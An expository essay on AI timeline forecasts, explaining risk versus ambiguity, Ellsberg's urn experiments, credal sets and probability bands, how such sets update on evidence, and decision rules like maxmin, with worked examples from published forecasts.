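# Reporting AI timelines as sets of probabilities, and separating belief from attitude to ambiguity

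## Timeline forecasts, unknown probabilities and the betting view of belief

An AI timeline forecast gives the probability that some defined level of artificial intelligence will have arrived by each of a series of dates. Research groups, survey organisations and individual forecasters publish such forecasts, usually with a single probability for each date. The evidence behind these numbers is thin, because there is no set of comparable cases in which to count how often AI had arrived by a given date. A forecaster may therefore doubt that any one number is right. Since the 1920s, economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued about what such doubt amounts to and how it should affect what a person reports and does.

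### The forecast as a curve

A plot of the probabilities against the dates is a curve that never falls, because whatever has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2040. This curve is called a cumulative distribution function (CDF), and a few points are enough to draw one. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents to a large survey of AI researchers each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combine the results.

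Forecasters commonly summarize the curve by its median and its 80% range. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% range runs from the date at which it crosses 10% to the date at which it crosses 90%. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a typical example in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Lifland forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The 10th percentile was mid-2027, the median mid-2032 and the 90th percentile 2085, so the range extends five years before the median and more than fifty after it. Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates, but the lopsided shape is common. Even with such a wide range of dates, the curve has exactly one probability for each date, so the width of the range doesn't mean that the probabilities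 themselves are uncertain.

Forecasts are easy to misread when they come with conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Supposing that it happens, the experts' medians were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The headline date is therefore 2050. Multiply through by 80%, though, and the curve stands at about 20% in 2039, 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065. It crosses 50% some years after 2050, and it never reaches 90% this century. (The multiplication is rough, since it combines medians of separate answers.)

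The milestone matters at least as much as the condition. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A different definition can move the date by decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that produced a median of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), lists several other things people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has taken over AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Forecasters also have to say what they assume about policy. The AI Futures Project admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had been unclear on this point, and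 that some of its forecasters had assumed no slowdown while its documentation implied an allowance for one. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished uncertainty that people can measure with numerical probabilities, as with dice, from uncertainty that they cannot. He called the first kind risk. He thought numerical probabilities did not apply where the decision-maker does not know the relevant frequencies, where calculation from first principles is impossible, or where the event is in some sense unique. The arrival of a given level of AI fits all three descriptions.

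Forty years later, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg gave the unmeasured kind of uncertainty its current name in economics, ambiguity. He described ambiguity as a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". Present-day usage is simpler, with risk meaning that the probabilities are known and ambiguity meaning that they are not. Ellsberg did not think ambiguity meant total ignorance. Someone can use all the available evidence to reach a best estimate and still ask how much to trust it.

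Ellsberg also listed signs of ambiguity, such as scanty information or wide differences between people's expectations, and named the results of research and development as a likely case. Expectations about AI timelines do differ widely. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The institute's experts, asked in April and May, had given a weaker milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on later evidence about the pace of progress at one company, which explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

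A third term, deep uncertainty, comes from a literature on long-range planning problems such as climate adaptation and water supply. It covers situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. An urn with an unknown mix of balls is ambiguous, but everybody agrees how the draw works. Timeline forecasters have no such agreement about which model to use. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts that some have estimated the computing power needed to match a human brain, others have extrapolated the revenue of AI companies until it rivals the world economy, and the AI Futures Project extrapolated performance on coding benchmarks. A brain-based report from 2020 had a median of 2050, while the revenue trend reaches $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. Newer data can close part of such gaps. One brain-based model that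 pointed to 2040 when it came out gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated inputs, but updating the inputs does not settle which quantity a forecaster ought to extrapolate.

### Bets as evidence of belief

An old and powerful reply to Knight is that people act on uncertain events all the time, and their actions show how likely they think the events are. Ellsberg illustrates it with a puzzle from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Two cricket captains agree to throw a die to decide who bats first. Australia bats if a one comes up, and England bats otherwise. Shackle held that the only meaningful answer to "Who will bat first?" is that we do not know. Ellsberg's answer was to bet on England and offer good odds.

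Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s turned this thought into a theory, subjective expected utility. A person who obeys it has a utility for each outcome, U, and a probability for each event, P. A bet that pays x if event E happens and y if it does not is then worth

P(E) × U(x) + (1 − P(E)) × U(y).

On the betting view of belief, a person offered the same prize on either of two events will choose the event they think more likely. Because the prizes are the same, the person's taste for money or for risk does not affect the choice. Comparing an event with a known chance gives a number. If someone finds a prize on "an Automated Coder exists by January 2030" exactly as good as the same prize on a 60% lottery, the view assigns them a probability of 0.60 for that event, even though no frequencies exist. If the person's choices are orderly enough, every uncertainty becomes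 a risk, and Knight's distinction between the two loses most of its importance.

"Orderly enough" means that the choices satisfy certain axioms. Savage's most important axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that amount should not affect which bet a person prefers. Savage thought almost no other principle of decision was so readily accepted, and Ellsberg agreed that the axioms look right in most situations. The theory is both a standard of rational choice and a way to measure belief, so a reflective person who deliberately broke the axioms would be a problem for both uses.

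### The two-colour urn

Ellsberg described a situation in which many reflective people do this. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an undisclosed proportion. A person wins $100 for drawing the right colour and nothing otherwise.

Within either urn, people typically don't mind which colour they bet on. But when the colour is fixed and they choose between the urns, Ellsberg reported that most would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one, whether the colour is red or black.

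No probabilities are consistent with these answers. If the person's probabilities of drawing red and black from the unknown urn are r and b, then r + b = 1. Preferring the known urn for red means that r is less than 0.5, and preferring it for black means that b is less than 0.5. Then r + b is less than 1, which is a contradiction. The indifference between colours also implies that r and b are equal, hence 0.5 each, and a person with those probabilities should not care which urn they draw from. An unusual attitude to money cannot explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two prizes.

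Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he could cite supporting results from a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman. His evidence was persuasive because of who the subjects were and what they did on reflection. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others broke them, thought it over and wished to go on breaking them. Savage was among this second group when Ellsberg last tried the problem on him. Letting people draw a small sample from the unknown urn, such as two red balls and two black, reduced but did not eliminate their reluctance to bet on it.

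Ellsberg never let the person choose both the colour and the urn. Someone who could choose both could pick the colour by tossing a coin, and would then have exactly a one-half chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever its mix. Paying extra for the known urn is harder to defend once the person has noticed this.

In a second example of Ellsberg's, many people's preferences violate the sure-thing principle directly. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The second choice only adds the same prize for yellow to both bets, yet the preference reverses. Ellsberg pointed out that the person betting is far from ignorant. The chance of red is one third, and the chance of black is between zero and two thirds. The distributions that the person cannot rule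 out form what later writers call a credal set.

### Matching probabilities

The urn choices show that something besides a single probability affects how people choose, but not how large the effect is. Economists measure it using matching probabilities. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) defines an event's matching probability as the known chance at which a person is indifferent between winning a prize with that chance and winning the same prize if the event happens.

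Swapping red balls for black gradually makes the known urn worse for a bet on red. If a person stops preferring it to the unknown urn once only 40 of its 100 balls are red, their matching probability for red from the unknown urn is 0.40. If the same exercise with black also gives 0.40, the two matching probabilities add up to 0.80.

Red and black cover every possibility, so if the two answers were probabilities they would add up to 1. They fall short by 0.20, so they cannot reflect belief alone. *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) would explain the gap by saying that the person believes each colour has probability 0.5, and that a separate function, reflecting pessimism about unknown odds, turns 0.5 into a decision weight of 0.40. (Such weights form a capacity, and unlike probabilities they need not add up to 1.) The same answers could also come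 from a person who holds a credal set in which the chance of red runs from 0.40 to 0.60 and who judges every bet by its worst case, which makes red and black worth 0.40 each.

Nothing in the information about the urn favours red over black, so we can treat the two colours symmetrically. Baillon and colleagues stress that natural events lack this symmetry. A forecaster might have a matching probability of 0.55 for "an Automated Coder exists by January 2030" and 0.25 for "no Automated Coder exists by January 2030", which again sum to 0.80. If pessimism lowered both by the same amount, the forecaster's underlying belief in the first event is 0.65. If it lowered both in the same proportion, that belief is 0.55 divided by 0.80, or about 0.69. The forecaster may also hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one. The two matching probabilities are not enough to tell which of these is right.

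### Scoring a stated probability

Forecasters state a number that someone may later score, and seldom choose between lotteries. The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026), write as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A timeline can be scored this way by picking a date and asking whether the milestone arrived by then.

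Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives a score of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, both of which are worse. In general, a forecaster with probability p who reports f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest only when f = p. A score is called strictly proper if the honest report always has a better expected score than any other report.

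A small change to the scoring rule can remove this property. If we score the same forecaster by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, the honest answer of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48, while an answer of 100% has one of only 0.40. An index that Kučinskas and colleagues proposed, based on the square root of the Brier score, had the same problem. They at first described it as strictly proper too, but the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction after a reader objected.

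The calculation for the Brier score assumes that the forecaster "really thinks the chance is 0.6" and cares only about the expected score. Ellsberg's subjects make both assumptions doubtful. A scored forecast is a kind of bet, so whatever lowered 0.5 to 0.40 at the urn could also affect a stated probability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, found a model's 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and reported 60%. Halstead's reasons concerned things the model left out, so the change seems to reflect belief, but nobody could distinguish that from an attitude to ambiguity by looking at the number alone.

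When the evidence does not single out one probability, should a forecaster still report one curve, or a set of them? How far do optimism and pessimism about unknown probabilities shift the numbers that forecasters state? Can anyone who sees only a forecaster's answers and choices separate the forecaster's belief from their attitude to ambiguity?

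## Sets of arrival-date distributions: calculating, updating and choosing

A forecaster who cannot settle on one curve can report several. Suppose someone thinks that the milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year until it comes, and can place this yearly chance somewhere from 5% to 20% but no more exactly than that. (The figures keep the arithmetic short. They are not an estimate for any real milestone.)

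If the yearly chance is q, the chance of n years passing without the milestone is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that it arrives within n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At 5% a year, the chance within four years is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. At 20% a year, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59.0%. The median wait is 13.5 years at 5% and 3.1 years at 20%, so a range of 5% to 20% for the yearly chance gives a range of more than ten years for the median.

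### From a set to a pair of curves

Each yearly chance yields a complete distribution of arrival dates, and the distributions that the forecaster does not rule out make up the credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one ordinary probability distribution and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs. A person might report a set because they are unsure what they think. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi held that a set can also express a clear opinion that any single number would be arbitrary given the evidence.

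An event's lower probability is the lowest that any distribution in the set gives it, its upper probability is the highest, and the two are the ends of its probability interval. Here the interval for arrival within four years is 18.5% to 59.0%. The interval for no arrival within four years is 41.0% to 81.5%, since the distribution that makes an event least likely makes its opposite most likely. The two lower probabilities add up to only 59.5%. The matching probabilities for Ellsberg's urn also added up to less than 100%, and lower probabilities, like them, form a capacity.

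These numbers can be read as betting prices. On the account in Seamus Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022), the forecaster would pay any price below 18.5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the milestone arrives within four years, and would sell such a ticket at any price above 59.0 cents. Between those prices, the forecaster need not trade. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, likens the gap to the spread between the buying and selling prices of a share. The older betting interpretation, which goes back to Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, uses a single price for both buying and selling.

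Working out the interval for every date gives an interval-valued CDF, which Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, draw as a lower and an upper curve. A few points on the curves are:

| Years from now | Lower curve (5% a year) | Equal mixture | Upper curve (20% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 38.8% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 64.7% | 89.3% |
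| 20 | 64.2% | 81.5% | 98.8% |

Reading across the band at 50% gives a range of medians, from 3.1 to 13.5 years. This differs from the 80% range of a single curve, which for the 5% curve runs from about 2 to 45 years. In this example, each edge of the band is itself a distribution in the set. In a more complicated set, one distribution may supply the lower edge at early dates and another at late dates, in which case no single distribution in the set matches the whole lower edge.

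The middle column mixes the two extremes in equal parts, as a forecaster would who thought each equally likely to be right. Its median is just under 6 years, well below 8.3 years, the midpoint of the two extremes' medians. Adding such mixtures to the set never widens a probability interval, because an average of two probabilities lies between them. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) treats a set as equivalent to the same set with all its mixtures added, because both give the same range of expected payoffs for any action. From here on, the set includes every mixture, though this can change the result of one of the decision rules below.

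### What the two curves leave out

A reader who receives only the two curves knows less than the forecaster who drew them. Engineers call such a pair of curves a p-box. According to a lecture for the Belief Functions and Applications Society (2025), a p-box represents every distribution whose curve stays between the two. The reader therefore can't tell which of these distributions were in the forecaster's set, and most were not.

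In every distribution in the original set, the milestone has a 5–20% chance of arriving in the fifth year if it has not arrived in the first four. But if we check the curves once a year, one that fits inside the band rises from 18.5% after four years to 67.2%, the upper limit, after five. This makes the conditional chance (67.2 − 18.5) / (100 − 18.5), or about 60%. Another curve that fits is at 59.0% after both the fourth and fifth years, which makes the chance zero. The band limits the curve's height at each date but barely constrains how much it rises between dates, so the reader recovers an interval of 0–60% where the forecaster meant 5–20%.

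Abdellaoui and colleagues accept that the curves lose information, but reply that they are often enough for the purpose and easier to communicate. That seems right for someone who only wants to know about one date. Anyone who will have to revise the forecast as years go by also needs to know the assumption behind the curves, which in this case can be stated in one sentence.

### Grading the sets by confidence

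A credal set has a sharp boundary. It might include a yearly chance of 5% and exclude one of 4%, although it is hard to believe that the evidence supports a cutoff exactly there. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, describes the difficulty of placing the boundary. If the set includes every distribution that is logically consistent with the evidence, the intervals become very wide and decisions based on them very timid. If the decision-maker excludes implausible distributions, somebody has to choose how implausible a distribution must be to be left out.

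Brian Hill proposes keeping several nested sets of probabilities, each tagged with a level of confidence. In his example about tomorrow's weather, the chance of rain is 0.4 to 0.6 in the innermost set, 0.3 to 0.7 in the next and 0.1 to 0.9 in the third. Confidence rises as the sets grow, because a vaguer claim is less likely to be wrong. A timeline forecaster could similarly give a yearly chance of arrival of 10–15% with low confidence, 5–20% with medium confidence and 2–40% with high confidence. The chance of arrival within four years is then 34–48%, 18.5–59% or 8–87%, depending on how much confidence the reader wants.

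The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already publishes findings of nearly this form. In its fifth assessment, it judged with high confidence that if carbon dioxide doubled, the world would "likely" (a 66–100% chance) eventually warm by between 1.5 and 4.5°C. It judged with medium confidence that warming of more than 6°C was "very unlikely" (0–10%). Bradley and colleagues show how nested sets of distributions could underlie such statements.

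Their scheme needs only a ranking of the sets. A forecaster could instead attach a numerical weight to each distribution, but averaging the distributions with those weights gives a single curve again, which no longer reflects the caution that led the forecaster to use a set. Some models in economics avoid this by penalising spread before averaging. But they still need the weights, and someone who has trouble naming one probability is unlikely to find it easier to name precise weights for a set of distributions.

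Grading sets by confidence also lets the stakes affect the choice. The usual rules, including expected utility, recommend the same choice when every payoff is multiplied by 100,000. Bradley and colleagues find this hard to accept when they compare a small chance of a nuclear accident with a small chance of being caught on a bus without a ticket. In Hill's model, the stakes determine how much confidence the decision-maker requires, and the decision-maker uses the smallest set that meets that requirement. How much confidence to require at given stakes is a matter of taste.

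*Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) defends the scheme against a critic who recommended that the IPCC not adopt it. Applying the scheme to AI timelines raises a further difficulty, because confidence in a set is supposed to be confidence that it contains the "true" probability, and a one-off event such as the arrival of AI may not have one. Perhaps a forecaster who reports more confidence in a wider set can mean only that the evidence supports the wider claim better than the narrower one.

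### Four years without the milestone

Suppose four years pass and the milestone does not arrive. The standard procedure updates every distribution in the set separately, by the ordinary rule for conditional probability, and keeps all the results. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this the generalized Bayes rule. After learning B, the new lower and upper probabilities of A are the smallest and largest values of P(A and B) / P(B) across the distributions in the set.

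Four years without the milestone do not change a distribution with a constant yearly chance. Someone who is certain that the chance is 20% a year will still say 20% for the fifth year, and will think the delay was luck. An equal mixture of 5% and 20% a year does change. The four years have a probability of 0.8145 at 5% and 0.4096 at 20%, so seeing them roughly doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate. The weight on the 5% case rises from 0.5 to 0.8145 / (0.8145 + 0.4096), or 0.665, and the chance of arrival in the coming year falls from 12.5% to 0.665 × 5% + 0.335 × 20%, or about 10.0%.

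In the set that contains every mixture, the chance for the coming year ranges from 5% to 20% both before and after the four years. Nearly every distribution in the set gives a lower chance after the update, but the weights on the 5% case still cover everything from 0 to 1, because each possible final weight has some starting weight that leads to it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. After twenty years without the milestone, the interval is still 5–20%, even though twenty such years had a probability of only 1.2% if the yearly chance was 20%, and 35.8% if it was 5%.

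If the forecaster limits the starting weight on the 5% case to between 0.2 and 0.8, the interval for the coming year starts at 8–17%. After four years without the milestone, the interval is about 6.7–15.0%, which is lower but hardly narrower. After twenty years without it, the interval is about 5.1–6.7%.

The narrower starting interval does not explain this, because a set of constant yearly chances from 8% to 17% starts with the same interval and never moves from it. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* proved a similar result for a coin of unknown bias. A person who rules nothing out can see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and still have an interval from 0 to 1 for heads on the next toss. Requiring every distribution to start with a chance of heads between, say, 0.1 and 0.9 does not solve the problem. For any value in that range, the set still includes a distribution so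 concentrated on that value that the thousand tosses leave it there.

So the forecaster has to limit the commitment as well as the starting value. Seamus Bradley considers distributions for which the chance of heads, after h heads in n tosses, is

(h + λγ) / (n + λ).

Here γ is the starting chance of heads and λ is the number of tosses the starting opinion is worth. If λ is at most 10, the thousand tosses shrink the interval to 0.495–0.505, whatever the value of γ. Without a limit on λ, the set includes a distribution with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1,000,000, and the same tosses lower its chance of heads only to 0.8996. But somebody must choose the limit, so a forecaster who turned to sets to avoid picking numbers without evidence still has to pick one. The same objection applies to the 0.2 and 0.8 in the timeline example.

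Another option is to keep the set and change the updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions discarding distributions that gave the evidence a very small probability, but cautions that nobody has fully worked this out. The timeline forecaster would also have to choose a cutoff, which is one more arbitrary number. If the forecaster discards every distribution that gave the twenty years less than a tenth of the probability that the best one did, the top of the interval falls from 20% to about 15%.

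Dempster's rule, which Gong and Meng compare with the generalized Bayes rule, needs no cut-off. Its new upper probability is the highest probability that any distribution gives to four years without the milestone followed by arrival in the fifth, divided by the highest that any distribution gives to four years without the milestone. That is 8.2% divided by 81.5%, or about 10%, so the set with every mixture goes from 5–20% to roughly 5–10% after only four years. However, the 8.2% comes from the 20% hypothesis and the 81.5% from the 5% hypothesis, so it is not obvious why a forecaster should believe the result. Gong and Meng show that the available rules often contradict one another, and they conclude that choosing between them takes judgement about the problem at hand.

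### When learning widens the interval

Updating a set can also make an interval wider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White. Somebody takes a statement X and writes whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. They then paint the coin so that only the writing distinguishes heads from tails, and toss it. An onlooker who knows nothing about X gives heads a probability of exactly one half.

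The coin lands with X showing. If X is true, X is on the heads side, so the coin has landed heads. If X is false, it has landed tails. Heads is now exactly as probable as X, and the onlooker's interval for X is 0 to 1, so the onlooker has gone from a precise probability of one half for heads to complete ignorance. Had not-X come up, heads would have been as probable as not-X, and the interval would again have been 0 to 1. This is dilation, and here the onlooker knows before the toss that it will happen. The effect is milder when the interval for X is narrower. If it were 20–60%, the interval for heads would become 20–60% when X comes up and 40–80% when not-X does.

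Each distribution in the set updates in the ordinary way. A person who was fairly sure of X would rightly take seeing X as evidence for heads, and one who doubted X would take it as evidence for tails. The set includes both opinions, and nothing in it indicates which is right.

Dilation seems less strange in a medical example from Gong and Meng. Two patients enter a trial, and a lottery decides which of them gets treatment I and which gets treatment II. Before the lottery, each has an even chance of improving more than the other, by symmetry. Once we hear who got which treatment, that chance depends on which treatment is better, and we know nothing about that. The even chance came from the lottery, so it no longer applies when we know the result. A timeline forecaster could face a similar situation if a lab drew lots between two research programmes. The lab would have an even chance of picking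 the faster one until the forecaster learned which one it drew.

Under the same updating rule, no experiment with finitely many possible results is guaranteed to pull in both ends of an interval. For the distribution at the top of the interval, the probabilities after each possible result must average out to its current probability, so at least one result leaves it as high or higher. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) proves a result of this kind and looks for other updating rules under which intervals can be guaranteed to narrow. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) tries a model with several orders of confidence, where the higher orders are confidences about confidences. Dilation can still occur at the lower orders, but the highest order implies first-order confidences that effectively do not dilate. Part of the argument for this rests on a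 conjecture.

Philosophers disagree about whether inertia and dilation are good reasons not to report sets at all. Xu (2025) argues in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* that inertia can also make a person's opinion depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after receiving the evidence.

### A crash plan and a slow plan

Suppose a funder has to choose between two safety programmes. A crash plan is worth 10 if the milestone arrives within four years and nothing otherwise. A slow plan is worth nothing if the milestone arrives within four years and 4 otherwise. If p is the chance of arrival within four years, the crash plan has an expected value of 10p and the slow plan 4(1 − p). These are equal when p is 2/7, or about 28.6%, and the crash plan is better when p is higher. For a funder who uses the equal mixture, p is 38.8%, so the crash plan is clearly better,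 with an expected value of 3.88 against 2.45 for the slow plan.

Across the whole set, p ranges from 18.5% to 59.0%, so the crash plan is worth between 1.85 and 5.90 and the slow plan between 1.64 and 3.26. Under the least controversial rule, dominance, the funder rejects an option if another does at least as well under every distribution in the set and better under some. Neither plan dominates the other, because the slow plan is worth more at 5% a year and the crash plan is worth more at 20%.

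Dominance therefore leaves the funder undecided rather than indifferent. If the two plans were exactly equally good, a small bonus for the crash plan would make it the better choice. Here the bonus would have to reach about 1.4 before the crash plan was better under every distribution. Singh and colleagues point out that a forecaster with a set of distributions faces the same indecision when choosing what to report.

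Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best of all those available. Both plans pass. Adding a safe plan worth 2.5 whatever happens shows how the rule differs from pairwise dominance. Neither of the original plans dominates the safe one, because the crash plan is worth only 1.85 at 5% a year and the slow plan only 1.64 at 20%. But whatever p is, at least one of them is worth 2.86 or more, so the safe plan is never the best of the three and E-admissibility rules it out. The rule doesn't rank the options it permits. Levi thought that a rational person could face several permissible rankings at the moment of choice.

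Maxmin scores each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set and selects the option with the highest score, so it always gives a single answer unless there is a tie. The crash plan scores 1.85, the slow plan 1.64 and the safe plan 2.5, so maxmin selects the safe plan, even though that plan doesn't have the highest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. Someone who thinks that one of the distributions is right, but doesn't know which, may find this perverse. Defenders of maxmin will answer that the funder doesn't know which one is right, and that the safe plan limits the damage.

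Without the safe plan, suppose the funder can divide the budget between the crash plan and the slow plan, with each paying in proportion to its share. When a fraction x goes to the crash plan, the funder gets 10x if the milestone arrives within four years and 4(1 − x) if it does not. The smaller of these payoffs is largest when the two are equal, which happens at x = 2/7. With 2/7 in the crash plan and 5/7 in the slow one, the funder receives 20/7, about 2.86, whatever the date. Any other split has a lower minimum expected payoff, because the set contains distributions with p above 2/7 and others with p below it. A larger share for the crash plan yields less than 20/7 in expectation when p is below 2/7, and a smaller share yields less when p is above it.

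The forecast has little effect on this answer, since any set whose interval for p has 2/7 strictly inside it leads to the same split, whether the interval is 25–35% or 0–100%. The split is E-admissible only if the set contains a distribution with p equal to exactly 2/7, because only then is the split as good as the alternatives. A constant yearly chance of about 8.1% gives this value, as does a mixture with about three-quarters of the weight on the 5% case. A set with only the two extreme distributions, without their mixtures, would have the same probability intervals but would not permit the split. Levi's rule is thus an exception to the principle that mixtures make no difference to decisions.

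Many people will find maxmin too pessimistic. α-maxmin scores an option by α times its lowest expected payoff plus (1 − α) times its highest, so α measures pessimism and α = 1 gives maxmin. The crash plan scores 5.90 − 4.05α, and the 2/7 split scores 2.86 for every α. The crash plan therefore scores highest when α is below about 0.75, and the split scores highest above that. The slow plan never does. Abdellaoui and colleagues take values of α above one half to be typical, which is compatible with either choice. At α = 0.5, both plans get the same scores as under the equal mixture, so a choice between them can't show whether the funder has a set of distributions and a neutral attitude to ambiguity or just a single distribution.

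If the funder uses sets graded by confidence, the stakes can also change the answer. For a small grant, the innermost set, a yearly chance of 10–15%, might be enough. Then p is at least 34%, so the crash plan dominates the slow one and even a maxmin funder puts the whole budget into it. For a large programme, the same funder may want more confidence, use the wider 5–20% set and choose the split.

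The way a set responds to evidence also affects these choices. Suppose that the funder faces the same decision every four years and the milestone still has not arrived each time. With the equal mixture, p falls from 38.8% to 32.1% after four years and 26.7% after eight, so the funder backs the crash plan twice and then switches to the slow plan. A maxmin funder who initially confines the weight on the 5% case to between 0.2 and 0.8 makes the 2/7 split each time until sixteen years have passed. The whole interval for p is then below 2/7, and the funder puts everything into the slow plan. A maxmin funder whose set contains every mixture still makes the same split after a century.

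## What published AI timeline forecasts report, and what their ranges mean

Almost no published AI timeline forecasts report a credal set. Many give ranges, but ranges that look the same can mean different things.

Suppose a forecaster, Ann, gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2060. The span from 2028 to 2060 is a range of dates within one distribution, and Ann has a single probability for each date. If Ann gives the milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, her colleague Bo gives it 20%, and they jointly report "a 20–40% chance", they are describing a disagreement, and each may be quite sure of their own number. Or Ann might get 40% when she extrapolates benchmark scores and 20% when she extrapolates revenue. Then 20–40% shows how far her answer depends on a modelling assumption, and she may well average the two and report 30%. The range is a probability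 interval only if Ann, having considered all this, still doesn't rule out any number between 20% and 40%. Bo's disagreement or the difference between her two extrapolations might be her reason for keeping the whole range, but neither forces her to.

Published ranges are hard to compare. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* charts how well-known forecasters changed their predicted dates between 2023 and 2026, and reports that their ranges were of such different types that converting them to 80% intervals took guesswork.

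### The 35–65% of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues gave the most prominent recent range of probabilities, a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Six people signed the forecast, and its wording, "We also predict a 35-65% chance", could describe either the spread of their six opinions or a single range they all share.

The range more likely reflects a spread of opinions. The sentence before it begins "all of us forecast" and links to a set of all-things-considered forecasts, and in the group's August update each author had published a separate curve. On this reading, the most cautious author is at about 35% and the boldest at about 65%. The boldest would gladly pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the milestone arrives in time, and the most cautious would gladly sell it at that price. If all six instead held the interval 35–65%, none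 of them would need to trade at that price.

The post contains other ranges, including one for the speed of progress. Its main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

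| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
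| Extrapolation of self-reported gains in labour productivity | Mid-2028 |

These dates differ by about a year and a half because they rest on different assumptions. The gap doesn't measure how unsure anyone should be. Much of the data comes from Anthropic or concerns it, so an error in that data could shift several rows of the table together.

A credal set drawn from a few colleagues who share a model can also be much too narrow. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 times or more by November. A credal set built from those distributions would therefore have had an upper probability below 4% for what METR's figures soon implied. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but the group went looking for what was wrong with the model.

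### How Kokotajlo's guesses become one curve

Kokotajlo's August forecast shows how a single distribution hides uncertainty about a model's inputs. The preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives.

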